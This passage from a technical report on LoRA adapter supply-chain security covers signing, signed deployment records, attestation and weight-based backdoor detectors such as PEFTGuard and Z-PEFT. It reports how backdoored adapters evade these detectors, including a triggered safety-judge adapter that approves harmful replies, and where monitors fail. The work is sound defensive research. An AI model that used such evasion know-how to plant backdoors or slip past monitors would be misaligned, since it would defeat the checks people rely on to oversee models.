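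The expected account in the last step is easy to get wrong. Anyone with an e-mail address can get a genuine certificate, so an impostor's signature is mathematically as good as the supplier's. If the bank accepts whatever name is in the signature file, the check proves almost nothing. The bank needs to learn the right account from somewhere other than the download page, which could be the contract if the adapter was made to order.

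Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on an IBM model with about 2 billion weights. Verification succeeded on the signed model and failed after the tester deleted its configuration file. This matters for adapters because an adapter's configuration file contains α, which sets the strength of the correction. With rank 16 and α = 32, the model multiplies the correction by 32/16 = 2. If someone changes α to 4, the multiplier falls to 0.25, an eighth of its intended value. The weights file stays the same, so a signature covering only the weights would still be valid.

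Chat templates and other supporting files need the same protection, but existing defences rarely provide it, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). Red Hat notes that signing each file separately isn't enough, because people can still combine signed files that their makers never meant to go together.

Signing takes little time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds. Their largest model, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent on hashing. Checking the signature took about 6 milliseconds on top of hashing. A 35-megabyte adapter is about a thousandth the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so a bank could check one before every load without a noticeable delay.

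*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model into memory, since the file may have changed on disk after it arrived.

The signing system can itself fail. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published in December 2026, describes a flaw in Sigstore that let someone with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, and anyone who checks signatures should make sure their software includes them.

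Today's signatures may also become unreliable over time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tested Sigstore, its default method was ECDSA, which isn't one of those standards. An organisation that needs to rely on its records for years should plan to sign them again with a newer method.

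### Approving the combination that runs

The system that answers the bank's customers or screens their messages is a base model with one or more adapters and a set of settings. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a system may combine models, adapters and prompt templates while it is running, and that the base model's developer, the fine-tuner and the operator each need to vouch for their own part. But even if all three do so, nobody has vouched for the combination. An operator with ten signed adapters can attach 1,023 non-empty sets of them to one base model. Every file in every set would have a valid signature, even though the operator might have tested only three of the sets.

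An attacker could use this gap without forging anything. An engineer at the bank might attach a properly signed adapter meant for another product, or move the fraud adapter to a newer base model where it works badly. To catch this, the bank needs a signed record of the exact combination it tested. If its guard model uses the fraud adapter with a second adapter for Polish messages, the record might look like this:

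| Field | What the bank records | Substitution that would fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hash of its manifest | A newer or altered base model under the same name |
| Adapters | Hash of each adapter's manifest, in a complete list | A different fraud adapter under the same name, or an extra adapter |
| Scaling | Fraud adapter 2.0, Polish adapter 1.0 | A server setting that reduces the fraud adapter to 0.25 |
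| Load order | Polish adapter first, fraud adapter second | The reverse order, where this changes the result |
| Template and settings | Hash of each file | A chat template with a hidden instruction |
| Evaluation report | Hash of the report | A report on another adapter, or an edited score |
| Number and expiry date | Record 7, valid until 31 March 2027 | Record 6, which approved an adapter the bank has since rejected |

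The bank records scaling separately because some software lets an operator multiply an adapter's effect when loading it. That changes the model's behaviour without changing any of the adapter's files.

Load order often makes no difference. For two ordinary LoRA adapters, the combined matrix is

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scaling factors. Addition gives the same result in either order, apart from rounding. Order matters if both adapters contain a full replacement for the same layer, because the second replacement may overwrite the first. It also matters if the server loads both under one name. Recording the order costs nothing and saves the bank from having to work out which case applies.

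If the evaluation report identifies the adapter only as "fraud adapter, version 3", someone could attach the report to any file with that label. The report should therefore contain the hashes of the base model and adapters that the evaluator tested, along with the scaling and other settings. It can't contain the hash of the bank's record, because that record contains the hash of the report, and each document would have to be finished before the other.

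The record number and expiry date guard against replay, in which an attacker reuses an old record that was once valid. *Modelstamp* warns of this for its shared-secret method, and ordinary signatures have the same weakness because they still verify after the signer withdraws approval. The server has to store the highest record number it has accepted and reject any record with a lower one.

Someone who can't change the server should sign the record, so that no single engineer can both swap an adapter and approve the swap. The record is useful only if the server compares it with what is loaded and refuses anything that doesn't match. Signing also adds work, because every new adapter version or base model needs another evaluation and signature. If the bank approves an adapter with a backdoor, the server will accept that adapter and reject any replacement that hasn't been signed.

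Merging and compression also make verification harder, because the file that runs is then different from every file the suppliers signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied quantization, a form of compression that stores weights with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. A third party often does the conversion and can sign the compressed file, but the signature doesn't show that the file is a faithful copy of the original, since a dishonest converter could also sign a backdoored version.

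To check a conversion, someone has to repeat it and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files and found that none published enough information to do this. The most common omission was the software environment, which matters because small differences in how computers round numbers produce different files. After working out two missing details for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor.

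Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the environment. The bank could do the same when it merges an adapter, and add the hash of the merged file to its record. Repeating the conversion would expose a dishonest converter, but not a source model that was already malicious, because an honest conversion of that model gives the same file every time.

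### Who supports signing, and who uses it

At ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed that publishers sign models as they upload them and that hubs make this the default. They also consider three objections: model supply chains may not be the most urgent problem, the tools are still changing quickly, and any workable solution could add too much overhead. They largely answer the objection about overhead with their timings. To deal with the changing tools, they propose that hubs do the signing, so that nobody has to build it into training software. It is harder to settle how urgent tampering is compared with other risks, because nobody knows how often it happens.

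CoSAI proposes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim states that a model has a particular hash, a provenance claim states how someone made it and from what, and a property claim states something else about it, such as its score on a test. Users decide whose claims to believe, and can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. An organisation would adopt the scheme in three stages, starting with plain signatures, then linking each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and finally letting software accept or reject models based on their claims. A fine-tuned model gets a new signature, so the bank's record fits the second stage, and the evaluation report partly fits the third.

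CoSAI's paper has editors from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, and contributors from companies including IBM, Dell and HiddenLayer. The support is broad, but the proposals are less independent of one another than they seem, because Mihai Maruseac of Google edited this paper, co-wrote the ICML paper and chairs the OpenSSF project that produced the signing format.

CoSAI also claims that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. That is true only for users who check the signature and already know whose it should be. A user who relies on a badge on the hub's website still has to trust the hub.

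A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats that software companies already use for these lists, can also describe AI models. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, gives an example in which a group of servers refused a model with a valid signature because its bill of materials showed an unacceptable licence. The same method could reject an adapter trained for the wrong base model. A bill of materials may be more useful after an incident, when an organisation needs to find every product that contains a suspect adapter. But it can be wrong even when it is signed, because the signature doesn't verify what its author wrote.

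Adoption is uneven. NVIDIA has gone furthest. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried signing models automatically at upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) is weak evidence that Kaggle does this routinely, because it says in one place that Kaggle has integrated the format but elsewhere calls the work an experiment and a prototype.

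Kaggle's design is convenient because uploaders don't have to do anything new. But the hub signs for whoever is logged in, so a thief who takes over an account would probably get a valid signature too. This is a realistic risk, since Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A signature made at the end of training, under a separate account, would protect against that thief.

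Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Fewer than 2% of its models used this feature, according to studies from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. The figure is old and doesn't count adapters separately. Adapter makers can also publish an OpenSSF signature on any hub, because the signature file is separate from the model.

Perhaps few users check the signatures that exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reported in July that publishers had begun signing in earnest, but operators still had to set up the check manually when a server downloaded a model. Red Hat ships a tool that automates the check for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers.

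### Official guidance and law

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, addresses adapters most directly. Its 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models includes malicious LoRA adapters as a supply-chain risk. OWASP recommends getting models from verifiable sources, checking signatures and hashes, and keeping an inventory of components.

NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures for a model and its components. An adapter counts as a component, although the advice is voluntary and concerns AI models in general.

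The EU AI Act doesn't mention adapters, but Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and gives tampering with training data and pre-trained components as examples. Once this duty takes effect, it would seem to cover malicious downloaded adapters. The Act doesn't prescribe signatures, so a company could try to comply in other ways. The duty also doesn't apply to many systems that matter here. For example, the bank's guard model would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act generally keeps fraud detection out of that category.

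### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the signer's account or key signed the file, and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the signer is honest, that the training data was clean or that the adapter does what its description says. The hypothetical bank got its adapter from a stranger, so a signature would only show that the next version came from the same stranger.

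Attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from, can be valid even when the file is malicious, but they can still help investigators trace an attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular open-source package for computer vision. According to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process and carried valid attestations, so anyone who relied on those attestations would have installed the malicious code. The attackers then used a stolen token to upload a second batch, which had no attestations. This difference let investigators separate the two batches and see that the attackers had used two routes.

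Supporters of signing can therefore reply that it is valuable because it makes attackers easier to trace, and that it was never meant to detect backdoors. If someone finds a backdoor in one signed adapter, operators can use the public log to help find what else the same account signed and withdraw those files too. This would be useful against a source that released the same hidden behaviour in many adapters, which *LoRATK* showed takes few resources. A supplier with a reputation or a contract to lose may also hesitate to sign something malicious.

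This reply is strong for established companies and much weaker for strangers. An attacker can open a new account in minutes and abandon it afterwards, and the log will then lead to an e-mail address that nobody uses. Deterrence works only if the signer's identity is hard to replace. A careful operator could accept only signers with a long public record or a legal address, but this would exclude many useful adapters by honest hobbyists. Tracing also starts only after someone has found the backdoor, and a signature doesn't help anyone find it.

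### Attested training and evaluation

Some researchers want evidence of how a model was trained that doesn't depend on the trainer's word. The most direct approach is for the trainer to give a verifier a full transcript of the training, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023. Meiklejohn and colleagues object that the verifier has to see all the training data, which companies often want to keep private. This approach is more promising for adapters than for whole models, because adapter training is short and the dataset may be small. A bank that hires a contractor could require the data and repeat the training itself.

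However, the repeated run might not produce an identical file. Liu and Tsai found that rounding differences can change the result of a simple conversion, so they can also accumulate over thousands of training steps. The bank would then have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a small malicious change could fit within that margin.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer show that the training followed the stated procedure without revealing the data. The guarantee is strong, but when Meiklejohn and colleagues reviewed these proofs in 2025, none had scaled to large models with a reasonable proof size and running time. Using an adapter doesn't help much, because the proof has to cover every training step, and each step still runs the whole base model even though it changes only the adapter's weights.

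Special hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *Atlas* (2025) combines such hardware with transparency logs to document a model from its data to its release. The trainer needs suitable machines, and everyone else has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes a much narrower check, verifying the signature at download, partly because operators can add it without new infrastructure.

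Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest a more modest step for training data. The trainer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the dataset and can later prove whether a particular item was in it without revealing the rest. If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a public collection of fraud examples, an adapter's trainer could show whether the committed data included them. This works only for items that somebody already suspects. A dishonest trainer could also commit to one dataset and train on another, unless hardware or a proof linked the commitment to the training run.

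None of these methods shows that the data is harmless. A trainer could deliberately use poisoned examples, follow the stated procedure exactly and obtain a valid attestation. A buyer would still have to inspect the data, which is possible if the trainer has to disclose it.

Trusted hardware can similarly attest an evaluation by signing a statement that a particular model received a particular score on a particular test. That would stop a supplier from editing the report or submitting a different model for testing. The evaluator may want to keep the test secret while the supplier wants to protect the model, so the hardware has to hold both, which makes this harder to set up. The score is only as informative as the test. A guard model that misses all fraud on one subject could still receive a genuine attestation for catching 945 of 1,000 fraudulent messages.

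## Scanning an adapter's weights for statistical signs of a backdoor

When an adapter's maker is the attacker, the file's signature is genuine and its ordinary test scores may be good, so a defender has to examine the adapter itself. One option is to scan the weights for statistical signs of a backdoor without running any text through the model. This suits a hub, whose operators have to screen thousands of uploads without knowing what might trigger a backdoor in any of them. They can't feasibly guess the triggers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and a trigger may instead be a topic or a writing style. Scanning avoids this problem because, as Bulut (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the weights responsible for the hidden behaviour are in the file whether or not anyone types the trigger.

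### What singular values measure

The product BA, which an adapter scales and adds to one of the base model's matrices, is a sum of simple pieces:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and adds one direction, u, to the output. Its singular value, σ, measures its strength. If σ₁ is 8 and σ₂ is 1, an input along v₁ changes the output eight times as much as an equally large input along v₂. The largest singular value comes first by convention, and a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero ones for each matrix.

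Singular values show how an adapter spreads its strength over directions. They don't record which directions those are, so an adapter that translates Polish and one that writes poetry could in principle have identical singular values. A scan of singular values can therefore work only if backdoored adapters tend to spread their strength differently from clean ones.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, expected the weights of backdoored adapters to differ from those of ordinary ones because a backdoor is a simple rule. Giving a fixed answer whenever a certain word appears may take only one or two strong directions in the weights, while an ordinary task may take many weaker ones. But some harmless adapters are also trained for simple tasks, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, and their weights might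 look much like those of a backdoored adapter.

The calculation is quick because *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the full product BA, which may have 16,777,216 entries. It factors B as Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A as Q₂R₂, where the Q matrices preserve lengths and the R matrices are small. The nonzero singular values of BA are then the same as those of R₁R₂ᵀ, which has only 256 entries at rank 16.

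### A detector that uses twenty numbers

The detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built examines a single late layer of the model. It looks at attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different words in the text. Attention has four main matrices, called query, key, value and output, and the detector computes five statistics for each:

- The leading singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the strongest piece.
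- The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²), is the overall size of the change.
- Concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ), is the strongest piece's share of the total.
- Entropy measures how evenly the adapter spreads its strength. If pᵢ is the share of piece i, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ).
- Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme entries dominate BA. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance.

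Two made-up adapters each have four singular values that add up to 10. The first has values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so its concentration is 8/10 = 0.8. Its shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and its entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.71. The second has values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, so its strength is spread almost evenly. Four equal values would give the maximum entropy, ln 4, or about 1.39.

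| Statistic | 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading singular value | 8 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 8.09 | 5.10 |
| Concentration | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 1.37 |

The detector should flag adapters like the first one. Kurtosis isn't in the table because it depends on the individual entries of BA. For example, nine entries of 0 and one of 10 have a kurtosis of 8.1, while five entries of 1 and five of −1 have a kurtosis of 1.

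Five statistics for four matrices make twenty numbers per adapter. The detector puts them on a common scale by measuring how far each one is from its average over a calibration set, in standard deviations. If σ₁ averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, an adapter with a σ₁ of 8 gets a value of 2. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, then multiplies the twenty values z by learned weights w, adds a constant b and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

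score = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The detector flags an adapter whose score is above a threshold.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration and another 50 of each for testing, with base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The detector perfectly separated the poisoned test adapters from the benign ones in all three families. In an earlier version of the study, the detector computed the five statistics once, on the sum of the four matrices, and caught 48 of 50 poisoned adapters with one false alarm among 50 benign ones. Treating the matrices separately seems to help because the most informative statistic differs between model families.

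These results are impressive, but in the earlier version the clean test adapters came from four of the same datasets as the calibration adapters, which makes the test easier than screening unfamiliar uploads. The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they say that whether it can resist an attacker who does is an open problem.

A worked example in the earlier version also contains inconsistent figures. One poisoned adapter is listed with a leading singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, so all its singular values must add up to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't be larger than that sum, but it is listed as 12.3. This may be a slip that doesn't affect the test, but it is a reason to want results from other researchers before relying on the method.

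### PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on the weights themselves

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on adapters known to be clean or backdoored. The network learns which patterns in the weights distinguish the two, so no statistics need to be chosen in advance.

Their program first multiplies B by A for the query and value matrices of every layer. The result has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, so one network can handle many ranks. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the input consists of 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the matrices, condenses this input. A few ordinary network layers then classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

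Training the network required many examples, so the team built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. They cover several base models and tasks such as classifying film reviews, sorting news articles and answering questions. The triggers include rare words, whole sentences, sentence structures and writing styles. Most settings have 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing.

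On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard classified every test adapter correctly in six of the eleven combinations of task and trigger tested, and its lowest accuracy was 98.3%. It needed fewer training adapters than the size of PADBench suggests, reaching 97% accuracy with 100 in one setting. An older detector, which classifies a model from its responses to a set of queries, reached only 51% accuracy on instruction-following adapters.

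One result raises doubts about whether PEFTGuard detects backdoors themselves. Sun and colleagues also made backdoored adapters with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The trigger produced the intended behaviour in only 11% of attempts, yet a version of PEFTGuard trained on AdaLoRA adapters identified every backdoored one. It may have been detecting traces of the poisoned training data instead. The researchers reasonably want to catch weak backdoors too, since even these can produce harmful output. But a detector that relies on traces of a particular dataset could work poorly against attacks that use different data.

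### Attacks that the detectors had not seen

A defender usually won't know which attack to expect, so Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one kind of attack and tested it on another, using adapters that sort news articles. In eleven of the twelve pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. Giving every adapter the same verdict would have scored 50%.

The AUC in those eleven pairings was better, ranging from 0.66 to 0.97. The scores often still ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones, but the threshold was wrong. A defender could correct it with labelled examples of the new attack, which the defender does not have. When the researchers trained on three kinds of attack at once and averaged the weights of several trained networks, accuracy on the fourth kind rose to between 90% and 95%.

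The network transferred well between most variants of LoRA, but it failed on AdaLoRA when trained only on ordinary LoRA adapters. Its AUC was 0.000, so it scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Pitzalis and colleagues similarly found that their own detector's AUC fell to 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters. A score can therefore mean the opposite of what a defender expects when the adapter was trained with a method unfamiliar to the detector.

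Pitzalis and colleagues also used PADBench to retest the singular-value detector, which had 97% accuracy on its makers' adapters. It did no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.48 when they calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another, and 0.47 when they left one attack out of a mixed calibration set. The comparison is a little unfair, because PADBench contains only query and value matrices and the detector normally uses key and output matrices as well. Pitzalis and colleagues also describe a detector with five statistics, which matches the earlier version and not the one with twenty numbers.

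Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, keeps more detail. Each layer's attention is split into parallel parts called heads, and for each head Z-PEFT computes sixteen statistics from each of the query matrix, the value matrix and their sum. For Llama-2-7B, that gives 49,152 numbers per adapter. When tested on an attack left out of training, Z-PEFT had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for PEFTGuard, but PEFTGuard's training was limited to 24 hours. Sun and colleagues' best version of PEFTGuard averaged 0.96 on the same four attacks, so it isn't clear which detector is more accurate. Z-PEFT is certainly faster to train, taking about half an hour. It does poorly in some tests, including one on an unseen attack against instruction-following adapters, where its AUC was only 0.64.

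*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying result. PEFTGuard caught none of the backdoored versions of four public adapters, made with the paper's new method, CBA. It passed every adapter in the test, clean or backdoored, so its correct verdicts on the clean ones are not evidence that it can tell the two apart. The paper gives only verdicts, not the scores behind them, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the backdoored adapters. One of the four was a safety monitor, an adapter for judging whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Its backdoored version approved harmful replies when the trigger was present.

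PEFTGuard had seemed resistant to evasion. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the strongest attempts to disguise an adapter usually ruined the backdoor, although some milder ones succeeded more often than not without harming ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that a detector can do well against the evasions its makers anticipated and still fail completely against an unexpected one.

### Adapters that suppress an ability

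All these detection studies concern backdoors with triggers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish such backdoors from a general drift in a model's safety behaviour, which needs no trigger. In their experiments, defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage. A detector for triggered backdoors may likewise not help much against an adapter that makes a model worse at something without a trigger.

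The backdoored safety judge covers part of this problem, because it lost an ability when the trigger appeared. A constant loss, which needs no trigger, could leave quite different signs in the weights. An adapter that makes a model refuse every chemistry question might be simple enough to have a high concentration. One that slightly weakens a model's reasoning on all subjects might spread its strength as evenly as a benign adapter does. Neither PADBench nor the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues can test these possibilities, because the bad adapters in both collections have triggers.

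Anyone using a weight scan for this purpose should first test it on adapters known to suppress an ability. The comparison group should include adapters with authorised restrictions, such as ones that stop a public model from discussing confidential material.

### What a flag means when bad adapters are rare

A test that raises no false alarms on 50 benign adapters could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 5.8%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, each benign adapter would pass with probability 0.942, and all 50 would pass with probability 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5%. On a hub with 100,000 benign adapters, the same rate would produce 5,800 false alarms. If each took two hours to investigate, one analyst would need about six years of full-time work to check them all.

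The same limit applies to the perfect scores in most PADBench settings, where the test set contains about 50 clean adapters. As a rule of thumb, a test on n clean adapters with no false alarms puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore require about 3,000 clean adapters and no false alarms. Bulut tested another way of examining weights on an unusually large set of 320 clean, fully fine-tuned models. The method flagged seven of them, or 2.2%, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.9% and 4.5%.

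The table applies these rates to a hub with 100,000 clean adapters. It uses the generous assumption that the scan catches every backdoored adapter.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real if 10 adapters are bad | If 100 are bad | If 1,000 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,800 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 2.2% | 2,200 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

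Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. With 100 bad adapters and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, only one flag in 59 would be correct. A hub that removed every flagged adapter would therefore delete the work of thousands of honest people.

A flag is still informative, because it multiplies the odds that an adapter is bad by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, the factor is 1/0.058, or about 17. For a random upload with odds of 1 to 1,000, the odds become 17 to 1,000. Suppose, though, that the hypothetical bank already saw a 2% chance of a backdoor in its fraud adapter, because a stranger made it and fraudsters would profit from it. The same flag would raise that chance to about 26%, which is enough reason to keep the adapter off the server until someone has investigated.

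A second check can remove many false alarms if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a hub applied a second check with a 5% false-positive rate to the 5,800 honest adapters that the scan had flagged. If the errors of the two checks were unrelated, 290 honest adapters would remain. With 100 bad adapters, about a quarter of the remaining flags would then be real. Another weight scan is a poor choice because an honest adapter with unusual singular values may be flagged by both. A test of the model's behaviour is more likely to have independent errors.

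### How to use a scan

A defender should recalibrate the scan for each base model and rank. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the statistics of 2,104 adapters on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Adapters for the same model family averaged 0.32, while those for different families averaged −0.15, so the choice of base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), the AUC of another weight statistic fell from 1.000 to 0.65 on a larger model.

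The effect of rank is easier to handle. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that changing the rank from 8 to 32 made only a modest difference to how well they could separate clean and poisoned adapters. But a threshold that Lelle had set at rank 16 detected no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. These findings are compatible because Lelle's statistic still separated the two groups perfectly at each rank, and only the threshold had to change. The defender can choose a threshold to match the rank listed in the adapter's configuration file. The constant α can also differ between adapters. These detectors examine BA without α, so two adapters with the same effect on a model may have very different Frobenius norms.

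PADBench has no ready-made examples for calibrating a scan on a recent model, because its base models date from 2024 or earlier. A hub could train several hundred clean and backdoored adapters for each popular base model and share the results with its users. It should set aside some of the clean adapters to measure the false-positive rate, choosing ones that resemble real uploads in task, training method and rank.

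On a smaller scale, the bank could train 60 fraud adapters on its own clean data and check whether the downloaded one has a higher concentration than all of them. An adapter of the same kind without a backdoor would have a 1 in 61 chance, or 1.6%, of ranking highest. But the stranger may have used different training settings, so an unusual value would be weak evidence of a backdoor without further tests.

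Before relying on a passing result, the bank should compare the matrices listed in the configuration file with those the scan examines. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only the attention matrices of one layer, and PEFTGuard's usual version examines only query and value matrices, so a pass is no evidence about changes elsewhere in the model. The bank should also scan the adapter before merging it, because merging makes the signs of a backdoor harder to detect.

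Even when the scan covers the right matrices, passing it is only weak evidence that an adapter has no backdoor. Suppose half of all attackers use methods that the scan always misses, as PEFTGuard missed CBA, and the scan catches 94% of the other backdoors. It would then miss 53% of backdoors overall. If the bank first estimated a 2% chance of a backdoor, a pass would lower that only to about 1.1%. The bank should therefore test how the guard model behaves, whatever the scan's result. In one of Bulut's experiments, a language model flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters when it read a summary of the weight changes, but flagged 41 when it read a summary of how the adapters changed the model's outputs.

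## Comparing the changed model with its base model

A high score from a weight scan means that an adapter's weights look unusual, but it doesn't show what the unusual part does. Weight diffing addresses this by comparing a changed model's weights with its base model's. The result is usually a list of words that the change makes the model more likely to write. A reviewer can judge the list without knowing the attack in advance. For example, if the hypothetical bank's fraud adapter promoted words about whales, a reviewer could see that something was wrong without a classifier trained on weight statistics.

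### What the difference contains

An unmerged adapter is already the difference between the changed model's weights and the base model's. If the adapter has been merged, a defender has to recover that difference by subtracting the base weights from the changed ones. Either way, the defender has to trust the base model, because any backdoor in it is also in the changed model and won't appear in the difference.

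The simplest case is a rank-one adapter, where A is a single row and B a single column. Suppose a guard model is so small that its internal state h has only three numbers, and an adapter on its last layer has α/r = 1 and

A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), B = (0, 3, 4)

The model multiplies h by A to get a single number that determines how strongly the adapter responds, then adds B times that number to the layer's output. For h = (3, 4, 0), the number is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the adapter adds (0, 15, 20). For h = (4, −3, 2), the number is 0, so the adapter adds nothing.

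An analyst can translate B into words using the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model stores a list of numbers for each. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its final state by each list, number by number, and adds up the results. Tokens with higher totals become more likely. Suppose the lists are (0, 1, 1) for "safe", (1, 1, −1) for "Tuesday" and (1, 0, −1) for "fraud". The same calculation on B gives 7 for "safe", −1 for "Tuesday" and −4 for "fraud", so the adapter pushes the guard towards "safe" whenever h points along A. If h points the opposite way, the adapter pushes the guard towards "fraud" instead. An analyst who looks only at B therefore has to check both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens.

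A is harder to translate, because it describes a pattern in the model's internal state and many different sentences could produce that pattern.

Real adapters contain many such pieces, and analysts usually decode the few with the largest singular values. They can do this directly only for matrices that write to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers pass along and add to. These are the last matrix in each layer's attention part and the last in its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The query, key and value matrices read from the stream, and their output goes through further calculations before anything returns to it. Many adapters, including all those in PADBench, change only query and value matrices, so analysts can't decode their B matrices directly.

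### Comparing weights, activations or outputs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's two writing matrices from the changed model's in each layer and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. They then run ordinary conversations through the changed model and record how closely its activations, the numbers it computes internally, line up with each direction. The monitor flags any later input for which this alignment falls outside the recorded range.

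The limit on the monitor's false-positive rate falls as it processes more ordinary conversations. After n − 1 of them, the next one has a chance of about 2/n of setting a new high or low in any given direction. With t directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be much lower, because one odd conversation may set new highs or lows in several directions at once.

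The monitor caught every triggered conversation for four of five LoRA backdoors that other researchers had made, and two-thirds of the triggered conversations for the fifth. Zhong and Raghunathan think it did worse on the fifth because that backdoor's trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. False-positive rates stayed below 0.5%. But the monitor works only on traffic, so it can't find a backdoor before someone uses the trigger.

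Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the monitor on three models that other teams had trained to lose certain knowledge or to stop producing harmful content. It flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of conversations about the suppressed material. These results are useful evidence about adapters that suppress an ability, which the test collections for weight scans leave out. For the model with the 36% rate, counteracting the change along the monitored directions restored 77% of its original performance on a biology test, so most of that knowledge was still there.

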